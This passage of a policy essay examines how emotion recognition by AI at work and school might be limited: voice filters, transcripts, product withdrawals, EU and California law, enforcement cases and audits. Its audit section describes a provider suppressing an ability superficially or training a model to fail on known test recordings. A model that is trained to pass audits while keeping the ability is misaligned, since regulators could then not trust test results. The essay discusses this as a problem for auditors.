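Aloufi and colleagues tested the filter on about 40 recordings from RAVDESS, a collection in which 24 actors speak two sentences with different emotions. The accuracy of an emotion recogniser fell by 96%. The word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) was 35%, so a manager who wanted only a summary of a call would get a poor one.

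In a second study, *Emotion Filtering at the Edge* (2019), Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle ran a filter on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. They used 96 recordings for training and 22 for testing, all neutral, happy or angry. Emotion recognition fell by about 91%, while the word error rate rose from 5.3% to 20.7%. Processing and uploading a recording took 41 seconds with the filter and 20 without it.

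Both studies show the recogniser's original accuracy only in a chart, and neither makes clear whether the reported fall in accuracy is relative or in percentage points. Either way, accuracy ended at no more than 4% in the first study and 9% in the second. Random guessing among the recogniser's seven or eight labels would have been right more often, so the recogniser was probably making a consistent mistake, such as labelling everyone "neutral", which is how the filter was meant to make them sound.

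A more serious weakness is that Aloufi and colleagues don't describe retraining the recogniser on filtered speech. An employer with access to the filter could run labelled recordings through it and train a new recogniser on the results. Researchers who work on hiding speakers' identities expect attackers to do this. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025) measures a system's privacy by the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves. The 2019 results show only that the filters worked against a recogniser that hadn't been trained on filtered speech.

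### How far emotion, identity and words can be separated

Much of the later research on voice privacy has tried to hide who is speaking while keeping the emotion. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) report the results of the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge, the third in the series, which drew 36 systems from 13 teams. Each system had to disguise a speaker's voice but preserve the words and, for the first time in the series, the emotional state. The organisers give the example of call centres, which can disguise the voices in their recordings but keep the emotion, then send the recordings to an outside company for analysis. Developers of voice assistants also want to keep emotion so that their products can respond to it.

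Making the voice in a recording unrecognisable is little help to a worker whose employer wants to know how she sounded. The call centre's records show who took the call, so the employer can still link an anger score to her. Tomashenko and colleagues consider preserving emotion compatible with the GDPR only if nobody can link it to the individual.

Still, the challenge provides better evidence than the 2019 studies on what processing removes. The organisers measured three things:

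- Identity: the error rate of an attacker who decides whether two recordings have the same speaker, at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Guessing gives 50%.
- Words: the word error rate of a transcription program.
- Emotion: the share of recordings that a recogniser labels correctly, averaged over anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech. Guessing gives 25%.

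The attacker trained on disguised speech, as a determined employer might. The emotion recogniser was trained only on original speech, so its results have the same weakness as the 2019 results.

The table also includes *EASY*, a later system that Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested on the same data. It first separates the speaker's identity from the rest of the speech, then the words, and treats what remains as mostly emotion.

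| Processing | Error in identifying the speaker | Word error rate | Emotions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71% |
| Transcribe the speech and read the text in a new voice | 49.5% | 3.8% | 30.6% |
| Convert the voice with blended features from other speakers and add back the emotion | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| EASY | 45.1% | 2.7% | 63.4% |

A system can therefore hide a speaker's identity almost completely while keeping most of the emotion and nearly all the words. It can also remove most of the emotion a recogniser finds in the sound while keeping the words, as the second row shows. Even then, the recogniser kept producing labels. It identified almost none of the sad recordings, so it averaged about 41% accuracy on the other three categories.

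Yao and colleagues also ran a test similar to a newer emotion filter, although they wanted to keep the emotion. They rebuilt recordings using only the part of EASY's data that is supposed to contain the words. The recogniser then identified 32.8% of emotions, not far above guessing, but the word error rate was 13.5%. The separation is useful but far from complete, because a transcription program still got about three-quarters of the words right when they used only the remaining parts, which are supposed to contain the emotion.

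People have habits of rhythm and melody in their speech that help identify them, and the same features change with their mood. Cai, Li Xinyuan and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy versus Emotion Preservation Trade-offs in Emotion-Preserving Speaker Anonymization*, trained a system to recognise speakers using only the features that an emotion recogniser extracts, and it partly succeeded. Removing emotion from a voice may therefore make the speaker harder to recognise, which would matter for a bank that verifies callers by voice but hardly at all for a meeting summary.

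Cai and colleagues could hide a speaker's identity while keeping the emotion when they gave the new voice a sample of someone else expressing a similar emotion. This worked well only when they chose the samples using recognisers trained on the same collection as the test. In the test, a recogniser identified 52.4% of emotions with those samples, but only 36.9% with samples chosen by an outside recogniser. The recordings came from one collection of actors, so the result may not hold in an office.

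### What a transcript removes and what it keeps

Converting speech to text and back has an advantage over the other methods. If the program creates the new recording from only the transcript and a randomly chosen voice, no recogniser can recover the original tone, however its developer trains it, because the transcript doesn't include the tone. Let E be the speaker's emotion, T the transcript and S the new recording. Then S can carry no more information about the emotion than T does, or I(E; S) ≤ I(E; T) in the notation of the acoustic surplus.

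The same inequality allows S to still contain as much information about emotion as the words do. The 30.6% in the table doesn't measure that amount, because a recogniser of vocal emotion may make little use of words. Other researchers have tested transcripts from the same collection, IEMOCAP, which consists of conversations between actors. *Emotion recognition by fusing time synchronous and time asynchronous representations* (2020) applied a language model to transcripts from Google's speech service, which had a word error rate of 40.8%.

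| Evidence | Emotions recognised, out of four |
|---|---|
| Transcript of one utterance | 46% |
| Transcript of the utterance and its neighbouring turns | 66% |
| The same transcripts and the sound | 72% |

With the surrounding conversation included, sound added only six percentage points. Sound might matter more at work, because actors in emotional scenes probably put more feeling into their words than people do in a budget meeting. But the experiment suggests that testing a transcript system on single sentences may underestimate how much emotion it can detect. A remark such as "OK, I'll do it again" reveals little until the reader sees the four complaints before it.

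Transcription mistakes give workers some accidental protection. *From Generative to Discriminative* (2026) reports that, on dialogue from *Friends*, replacing correct transcripts with machine-generated ones cut the best accuracy from 66% to 55%. With correct transcripts, text alone beat the best speech-only system by 47.3 to 43.3 on a score that weights every emotion equally. As transcription improves, a transcript will reveal more of what the speaker felt.

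An employer doesn't need special software to use this. *Large Language Model Based Generative Error Correction* (2024) set researchers the task of recognising emotion from machine transcripts, and notes that simple prompts to a language model had made the task feasible. One of the baselines was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which is very old by now.

A company that wants to withhold tone of voice also has to check what else its transcripts contain. Some transcription programs add notes such as "[sighs]", and time stamps show how fast people spoke and when they interrupted each other. If the employer keeps the recording, it can give the audio to another model.

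### Burger King and the count of friendly words

An employer can also monitor how workers treat customers without analysing tone or asking a model about feelings. In the Associated Press article *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, Durbin (2026) reported that Burger King was testing an AI assistant called Patty in 500 US restaurants. Employees can ask Patty how to make a menu item, and it alerts managers when a drink machine runs low. It can also track when employees say words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share this with managers.

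Burger King told the Associated Press that the feature was meant for coaching and was "not about scoring individuals". The Jerusalem Post, citing BBC News, similarly describes a friendliness assessment for each location. But Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* reports that the system scores workers. The company's statement is better evidence of its intent, but a manager who sees a location's results for a particular shift may be able to work out who was at the drive-through.

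By November 2026, *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, 2026) was describing Patty as a system in use to check that workers say "please" and "thank you". Burger King is also working on capturing tone of voice, according to The Shortcut's *Burger King has launched a war on manners*.

As reported, the feature doesn't require any understanding of emotion. A program that searches a transcript for "thank you" could produce the same count. Filtering the voice, erasing a model's emotion vectors or retraining it on different data would leave that count unchanged. The count would give a sullen worker full credit for saying the right words and might give no credit to a warm worker who uses different ones, such as "have a good one".

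It is doubtful whether this qualifies as emotion recognition, because the count only covers what employees say, and they can be polite without feeling any particular emotion. But the company uses the count to assess "friendliness", which is closer to judging an employee's attitude. If Burger King adds tone of voice, the system will be much more like the call-centre software that the EU prohibits.

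### Microsoft's withdrawal of a product feature

Microsoft's Face service lets developers send in a photograph and receive facts or guesses about the face. These once included emotions. Microsoft (2022) announced in June that it would no longer offer "open-ended API access" to technology said to infer emotional states from faces. An API lets one program use another, so the decision affected every product that relied on Face for emotion labels.

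Microsoft said it withdrew the feature because experts disagreed about what emotions are and because the link between expressions and feelings didn't hold reliably across regions, groups of people and uses. It added in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that customers could misuse emotion labels to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. The EU legislature later gave similar reasons for its ban, but Microsoft's withdrawal covered general use by all customers, not only employers and schools.

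New customers lost access on 21 June 2022, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023. Microsoft said it would retire detection of gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup on the same schedule. It made an exception for accessibility and kept using these abilities in products such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people, so it removed the feature from one service but not the ability from all its technology.

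Microsoft's present restrictions are looser than those it announced in 2022. Its documentation lists emotion and gender as retired, but age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup only as "limited". Customers with a responsible use can request access to these by email. The Face service still returns 27 landmark points on each face. A customer could train a separate emotion classifier on the points around the mouth and brows, though that would take more work than reading a label.

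Critics noticed the narrow scope at once. Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that Microsoft retired emotion recognition only in its Face service. The company had promised only careful analysis of other systems that infer emotions.

One of those other systems is Video Indexer, which extracts information from recordings. Microsoft's *Video Indexer general availability and beyond* described a feature that used words and tone of voice to detect anger, fear, joy and sadness. A later version, described in Microsoft's *Get text-based emotion detection insights*, uses only the transcript and gives each sentence one of those labels or none. Microsoft says the model doesn't infer people's emotional state, and warns customers not to use it to assess employees' performance.

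That distinction between a sentence and its speaker is hard to maintain when the transcript names the speaker. If the software labels nine of a worker's sentences "anger", a manager will probably conclude that the worker was angry. Microsoft had removed voice from the feature but still relied on a warning to stop employers from misusing it.

Customers can also get emotion detection from other providers. Google Cloud advertises image models that detect emotion, and a general-purpose model that accepts photographs may answer a question about a face without a dedicated emotion feature. Withdrawal works best for a product like Face, which returns a fixed list of results. A chatbot has no separate emotion score for the provider to remove, and a manager can type a question about someone's emotions. Microsoft covers such requests with a usage rule instead.

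### Which legal limits each measure fits

Providing a transcript without audio fits the EU ban most closely, as long as the Commission's interpretation holds, because a system that receives only words cannot analyse a voice. California's law isn't limited to biometric data, so an employer could still break it with the same product. To prevent emotion inference there by withholding evidence, a company would have to withhold the words too, which would leave the system nothing to summarise.

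| Measure | EU ban, as the Commission reads it | California's AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech filter | Helps only if a retrained recogniser also fails | Leaves the words, from which an employer can infer emotion |
| Transcript without audio | Keeps emotion analysis outside the ban | Leaves the words |
| No emotion labels for faces | Covers faces in that product, but not voices | Leaves voices and words |
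| No emotion output from any source | Covers every source in that product | Covers every source in that product |

Withholding the product feature fits California's law best, because that law depends on what an employer uses a tool for. If a call-summary product had no emotion score, mood label or box for free-form questions, employers would find it difficult to use it to identify emotions, whatever its underlying model can do. But the provider would also have to check the summaries for phrases such as "the agent became irritated", which also label emotions.

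Call-centre software can often record the employee and the customer on separate channels, so a company could apply a speech filter to the employee's channel alone. The model would still receive the anger in the customer's voice, but not the employee's tone. None of the other measures has this advantage. Filtering one channel would solve much of the problem of two people on one call, which changing the model's weights cannot solve. It would require a better filter than those of 2019, and the employer would have to leave it on.

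## Whether removal or usage rules stop real violations

An employer that wants to know how its workers feel can get around the removal by switching off a voice filter, changing suppliers or downloading its own model. Whether removal prevents a violation therefore depends on who is breaking the rule and how hard they will try. A usage policy applies to every customer once the provider publishes it, but it helps a worker only if somebody notices the breach and acts.

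### Four ways to break the rule

The table compares four violations. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

| Violation | Who could notice or stop it | What removal adds | What a usage policy adds | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor sells emotion scores for staff | Anyone who reads its advertising can notice; a regulator or the supplier of the underlying model can stop it | Ends the product, unless the vendor switches models | Lets the model's supplier cut the vendor off | The EU ban covers vendor and employer, California's law only the employer |
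| A manager questions a hosted general-purpose model | The provider, if it can tell the setting; otherwise a colleague or the worker | Blocks the request on that model | Gives the provider grounds to close the account | A fine for the employer, if somebody reports it |
| A company runs an open-weight model itself | Insiders and inspectors | Little, because the company can retrain the model or use an older copy | Little, because the developer cannot see the use | The main outside constraint |
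| A school tool reports engagement as a side function | Teachers, pupils and parents can notice; the school or vendor can switch it off | Takes away a figure that teachers would otherwise see by default | A warning that each teacher has to remember | The EU ban covers the school, and perhaps the vendor; California's law doesn't protect pupils |

A vendor of emotion scores is the easiest violator to find, because it has to tell customers what its product does. An EU authority can act against the vendor without finding an employer that uses the product, whereas California's authorities would have to pursue employers one at a time. The vendor's usage policy offers little protection, since the vendor profits from the use. But if the vendor rents its model from a company such as OpenAI, that company can check the vendor's website against its own terms and end the contract.

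The manager who asks a model to infer a worker's emotions from a call recording is much harder to find. The request takes a minute and may leave no trace outside the employer's account. The worker will probably learn of it only when the model's judgement turns up elsewhere, for instance in a warning letter that calls his tone hostile. If the model can't infer emotions, the manager gets no answer and may give up.

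Another California law, Senate Bill 947, could help at that point. The governor signed it on the same day as AB 1883, and it bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Xinhua reports that if such a decision relies primarily on an automated system, a human must corroborate it with relevant supporting information. A manager might have no such information beyond the emotion score.

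When a company runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no provider monitors how it uses the model. The developer could release a new version without emotion recognition, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, and further training may restore the ability. The licence may forbid emotion recognition at work or in school, but the developer can't see violations. Enforcement is then left to regulators, who would need a complaint from inside the company or another reason to inspect.

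Suppose a school's homework platform watches pupils through their webcams and shows teachers a bar labelled "engagement". No teacher asked for the bar, but many will look at it. Removing it would cost the vendor little and stop every teacher who would have used it only because it was there. A usage policy would leave the bar on the screen and rely on teachers to ignore it. The EU ban applies to the school once it uses the bar, but it is less certain whether the ban applies to the vendor.

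A vendor might also present the function as a safety measure. The Commission's examples of emotion recognition include systems that infer from a student's voice or gestures that the student is furious and about to become violent. A school that bought such a system would have to show that the system met the narrow safety exception.

### How easily an employer can replace a removed ability

Removing emotion recognition from one model achieves little if an employer can easily get it elsewhere. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) describe a small substitute in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. They rebuilt the software behind RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's facial expression, and published their code.

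Their first version had about 1,700 adjustable weights and sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise with 53.88% accuracy. Random guessing would be 25% accurate if the four categories were equally common. The improved version has just over 300,000 weights and reached 68.19%. The researchers trained it on 23,630 photographs, which they expanded to 259,930 by adding rotated, darkened, blurred and partly covered copies.

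The improved network takes up about 1.2 megabytes at four bytes per weight. A rough upper bound on its training computation assumes that the images measure 48 by 48 pixels and that the network applies every weight at every pixel, which overstates the work. Each image then needs about 300,000 × 2,304 × 6 ≈ 4 billion operations, where the 6 covers both running the network and adjusting it. A hundred passes through all the images would need about 10¹⁷ operations, or some three hours on a graphics card that completes ten trillion per second. Any employer that can hire a programmer could afford this.

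Small speech classifiers are also feasible to build. The Italian system in Ren and colleagues' unlearning experiment needed only about 3,000 recordings to reach 90% accuracy. It would probably do worse on office calls, which have background noise and weaker emotions.

An employer can also skip the training. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRouter*, used three open-weight models that accept text, sound and video, and turned emotion recognition into a multiple-choice question. Their program decides how much evidence the model needs for each remark:

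1. The model reads the words and gives each emotion a probability.
2. The program keeps every emotion whose probability is at least 1 − q, where q is a threshold that it calculated earlier from labelled examples.
3. If at most one emotion remains, the program accepts the most probable one. Otherwise it adds the sound and repeats the process.
4. If several emotions still remain, it adds the video and accepts the most probable answer.

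For example, suppose q is 0.7 at both steps. If the words give anger 45%, frustration 40% and neutral 15%, two emotions pass the 30% mark, so the model also receives the sound. If anger then rises to 75%, only anger can pass, so the program stops.

The results below are weighted F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100. The score combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, giving common emotions more weight. IEMOCAP, the collection of acted conversations described earlier, is labeled here with six emotions. MELD is dialogue from *Friends* labeled with seven.

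| Model | IEMOCAP, words only | IEMOCAP, EmoRouter | MELD, words only | MELD, EmoRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 40.7 | 46.1 | 60.3 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 41.4 | 49.4 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 37.8 | 42.6 | 59.7 | 62.7 |

These scores are mediocre. On MELD, Qwen3-Omni got 28.4% of remarks wrong whether it had the words alone, the words and sound, or the words, sound and video. Giving it sound and video for every remark lowered its score slightly, to 59.1. But the substitute is quick and needs little preparation. Qwen3-Omni took 0.38 seconds per remark with words and sound, so a call of 100 remarks would take under a minute. The program worked nearly as well with 100 labelled examples as with the full set. Yu and colleagues ran their experiments on four professional graphics cards, which a large employer could easily afford.

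An employer that loses access to a strong commercial model could get a weaker replacement within days, and workers would bear the consequences of the replacement's extra errors.

### Determined violators and convenient features

The substitutes matter most for employers who have already decided to monitor emotions. These employers will compare products, hire a contractor or run their own model, so if one provider, or even most providers, removed emotion recognition, it would only delay them.

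Some employers will seek out emotion recognition, but others will use it because it comes with software they bought for another purpose. A manager might buy a meeting transcriber for the transcripts and find a "team mood" chart in the weekly report. She wouldn't have paid for the chart, but now she looks at it before performance reviews. HR Dive reports that executives at the consulting firm Korn Ferry described emotion AI as spreading to more call centres, lobbies and offices, where some people advocate using it for hiring, training and safety monitoring.

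The value of removal depends heavily on how many employers are casual users and how many are determined ones, which nobody appears to have measured. Suppose removal stops 90% of violations by casual users and 10% of those by determined ones. It would then prevent 74% of all violations if casual users commit 80% of them, but only 26% if casual users commit 20%.

Removal could also make the remaining violations easier to find. If the office assistant can't assess employees' emotions, a manager has to look for a specialised product, and its vendor has to advertise. Some managers who would have secretly asked a general-purpose model would then buy a product instead, leaving invoices and a named supplier that a regulator can investigate. Others might find a free website abroad that keeps no records.

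### What providers can see

There appears to be no published case of a provider suspending a customer for inferring the emotions of workers or pupils. Providers may have done so privately, since they rarely announce why they closed an ordinary business account. But until one reports such a case, any claim about how well their usage policies deter violations is a guess.

An AI provider may know a customer's name and industry, and it may see thousands of recordings arrive with the same instruction to score the speaker's mood. But it usually can't see whether the speakers are employees, customers or paid actors. If an employer uses the AI through a software firm, the provider may see only that firm's account.

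Some business customers also have the provider delete their requests as soon as the model has answered. An automatic filter can still examine each request before it is deleted, but nobody can review past requests to investigate a complaint. Deletion protects the privacy of people in the recordings, including workers. A provider that kept every request to look for emotion monitoring would create a new store of sensitive data about the people it wanted to protect.

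Even a good filter would produce many false alarms, because most requests about emotions are lawful. Suppose a provider receives a million such requests, and 1% come from employers asking about their staff. A filter that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others would produce 8,000 correct alarms and 49,500 false ones. Only 14% of the flagged requests would break the rule, so the provider couldn't reasonably close accounts without investigating further.

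Monitoring works better on vendors than on individual managers. A vendor sends many similar requests and has a public website, so the provider can check a few hundred firms by hand. The provider also has a clearer legal reason to act, because the Commission expects it to respond to misuse it knows about.

### The enforcement record

In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority ordered an employer, Budapest Bank, to stop analysing emotions and fined it 250 million forints (roughly €700,000). The bank could continue other voice analysis if it complied with the GDPR, so the order in effect removed one function from one deployer's system.

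The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data and did not explicitly classify them as biometric. The dispute over what "biometric" means therefore need not limit orders like this one.

A more recent Italian case concerned Myndoor, a start-up that makes an add-on for the workplace chat programs Slack and Microsoft Teams. According to the company's privacy notice, quoted in a decision by Italy's data protection authority (Garante Privacy, 2026), an AI model analyses the text of employees' messages to assess their stress. Employees choose whether to switch it on.

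The dispute was about a weekly report for employers. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026) describes the report's safeguards. Myndoor produced it only if at least ten workers were using the add-on. The report covered the whole workforce instead of a single department, and the employer could view it but not download it. Only one company had ever received a report, and that company lacked the information to identify individual workers.

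The authority began its investigation after press coverage, inspected Myndoor on 3 and 4 June 2025, and closed the case on 14 May 2026 without establishing a violation, as Digital Policy Alert also records. It imposed no fine, but warned that future reports would probably break the law because an employer of a different size or structure might work out who was stressed. It told Myndoor to prevent employers from obtaining this information, even indirectly.

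The Italian authority cited Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, although the product analysed only written messages and, under the Commission's Guidelines, the ban does not cover text. A company that relies on the Commission's interpretation is thus taking a risk. But the authority issued its warning under the GDPR, so it did not have to decide whether the ban covers text. It also relied on Italian labour law, which forbids employers from collecting information irrelevant to a worker's job and makes some breaches criminal.

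The remedy supports a technical approach more than a contractual one. According to PPC Land, the warning requires a design that employers cannot access, and a contract forbidding access would not be enough. But Myndoor's model may keep its ability to estimate stress, and workers may still use it. The authority wanted to stop the result from reaching the employer.

Denmark has started to enforce the AI Act's bans. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the Danish digital agency, announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, including in the telemarketing industry (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*). The agency supervises the ban on emotion inference, according to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. It also supervises other bans, such as those on manipulation and social scoring,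 so the inspections don't establish that any telemarketer was analysing emotions.

By early December 2026, no authority appears to have published a fine under Article 5(1)(f). The best-known enforcement effort under the Act concerns lab incidents instead, judging by the headline of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The lack of fines may mean that employers obey the ban, that authorities haven't looked, or that violations are hard to find, and there is no way to tell which from the public record.

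The EU maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, so an authority could fine an employer with a turnover of €10 billion up to €700 million. Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* stresses that the actual fine depends on the case. The fine in the Hungarian case was much lower, at €700,000, though the authority imposed it under a different law.

California's AB 1883 sets a maximum penalty of $500 per violation but doesn't explain how to count violations. A call centre that analysed 100 calls from each of 400 employees might owe up to $200,000 if each employee counts as one violation, or $20 million if each call does. The text that GovBuddy reproduces also lets the Labor Commissioner order temporary relief before an investigation ends, which could stop the monitoring sooner than a fine would. The effect of these powers depends largely on how many cases public officials choose to bring.

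### How a regulator could check a claim of removal

If a provider said it had removed emotion recognition from a model, a regulator would need a way to test that claim. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of how to check that a company has made a model unlearn personal data. The company has reason to do less than it promises, because thorough unlearning makes the model worse and outsiders can't easily see what the company did.

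Their model of this conflict builds on the standard definition of unlearning given earlier, in which a smaller ε means the unlearned model is harder to distinguish from one that never had the data. The loss in performance is proportional to η²/ε, where η is the share of the training data the company must remove. Halving ε doubles the loss, and doubling η quadruples it. The formula comes from a mathematical bound for models simpler than today's general-purpose ones, and it describes removing data rather than abilities. Still, if emotion recognition comes from a large share of a model's training data, a provider would have a strong incentive to remove it only superficially.

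The same definition limits what an auditor can detect. The chance that an auditor's test flags the unlearned model as suspicious is at most e^ε·α + δ, where α is the chance that the test wrongly flags a model retrained from scratch. With α = 1%, ε = 2 and δ = 0, the test catches the company at most 7.4% of the time.

Lin and colleagues let the auditor run several independent tests and treat one failure as a breach. If each test has up to a 7.4% chance of catching the company, an auditor running thirty tests would catch it up to 90% of the time (1 − 0.926³⁰ ≈ 0.90). But if each test also has a 1% false-positive rate, the auditor would wrongly accuse a company that had retrained its model from scratch 26% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26). Reducing false accusations would also lower the chance of detection.

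It is much easier to disprove a claim that an ability has been removed than to prove it. If a model correctly names the emotion in 500 new recordings far more often than chance, it still has the ability, however the provider trained it. If n independent attempts all fail to produce an emotion label, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to 5%. Three thousand failed attempts therefore put the rate below 0.1%, but only for the kinds of requests the auditor tried, and a manager may think of a different kind.

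Documents alone would be a poor basis for an audit. Autischer and colleagues assessed their face classifier with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The first version's documented accuracy, about 54%, looked weak but ordinary. When they tested the network directly, they found that it assigned nearly equal probabilities to all four options for every face, which the accuracy figure did not show. Its chosen answer had a probability of only about 27%, compared with 25% for a uniform guess. Its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.38, close to the maximum of ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

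An audit could wrongly conclude that emotion recognition had been removed. A provider might report that the model's accuracy had dropped to the level of guessing, even though its probabilities still shifted consistently when a voice became angry. An employer with access to those probabilities could use them to recover the emotion label.

The study also illustrates the limits of self-certification. Autischer and colleagues improved the system, chose two of the catalogue's six subjects for assessment and then judged the result themselves, as they openly acknowledge. The system passed the fairness assessment although its accuracy for people over 70 was only 45.61%, partly because older people weren't the main audience for the art installation. That may be reasonable for art, but a provider assessing its own removal could similarly decide that a remaining weakness was outside its intended use.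 European standards for assessing high-risk systems were also incomplete at the time of the study, and those standards concern systems that are supposed to recognise emotions. An auditor of removal would need different tests:

1. Check that the model customers use is the one the provider submitted, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights. Repeat the audit after every significant update.
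2. Ask for emotions by name, then through synonyms, scores, rankings and practical tasks, such as choosing which workers need retraining. Count how often the system gives a real person a label or a substitute for one, whether or not it is right.
3. Cover every kind of evidence the product accepts, in several languages, with recordings from real workplaces as well as actors. Some requests should include a written guide to the signs of each emotion.
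4. Train new classifiers, including nonlinear ones, to read emotions from the model's internal activity, and compare the results with those from the unaltered model.
5. Train the altered model further on a small set of labelled faces or voices. If it recovers much faster than a comparable model that never had the ability, the provider had probably suppressed the ability without removing it.
6. Test what the provider promised to keep, such as accurate summaries of grievances and suitable replies to users in distress.

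An outside researcher could run the second and third tests through an ordinary account. The fourth and fifth require access to the weights, or a provider that runs the tests under supervision. Publishing the audit plan in advance might help, because in Lin and colleagues' model an auditor does better by disclosing how intensively it will inspect than by keeping it secret. The auditor should still keep the test recordings private, or the provider could train the model to fail on those specific recordings.

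The EU has some of the necessary powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Such a small team seems unlikely to repeat six kinds of test on every version of every large model, particularly when no law requires providers to remove emotion recognition.

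Regulators may develop some of the methods to enforce another ban. The EU's ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, with the same maximum fine as the emotion ban (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). To enforce it against a provider that didn't intend such images, an authority will have to test what a system can produce and whether its safeguards work. It could use much of the same procedure to search for hidden emotion labels, though a forbidden image is easier to recognise than a disguised judgement about someone's mood.

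Auditors would have a much simpler task if the provider had only withheld evidence from the model or removed a product feature. An inspector can check that a summariser receives no audio by following the data from the telephone system to the model. The inspector can check that a school platform has no engagement score by opening the teacher's screen, the exported files and the programming interface. These checks can establish whether this employer or school is receiving the forbidden inference, though not what the underlying model could do in another product.
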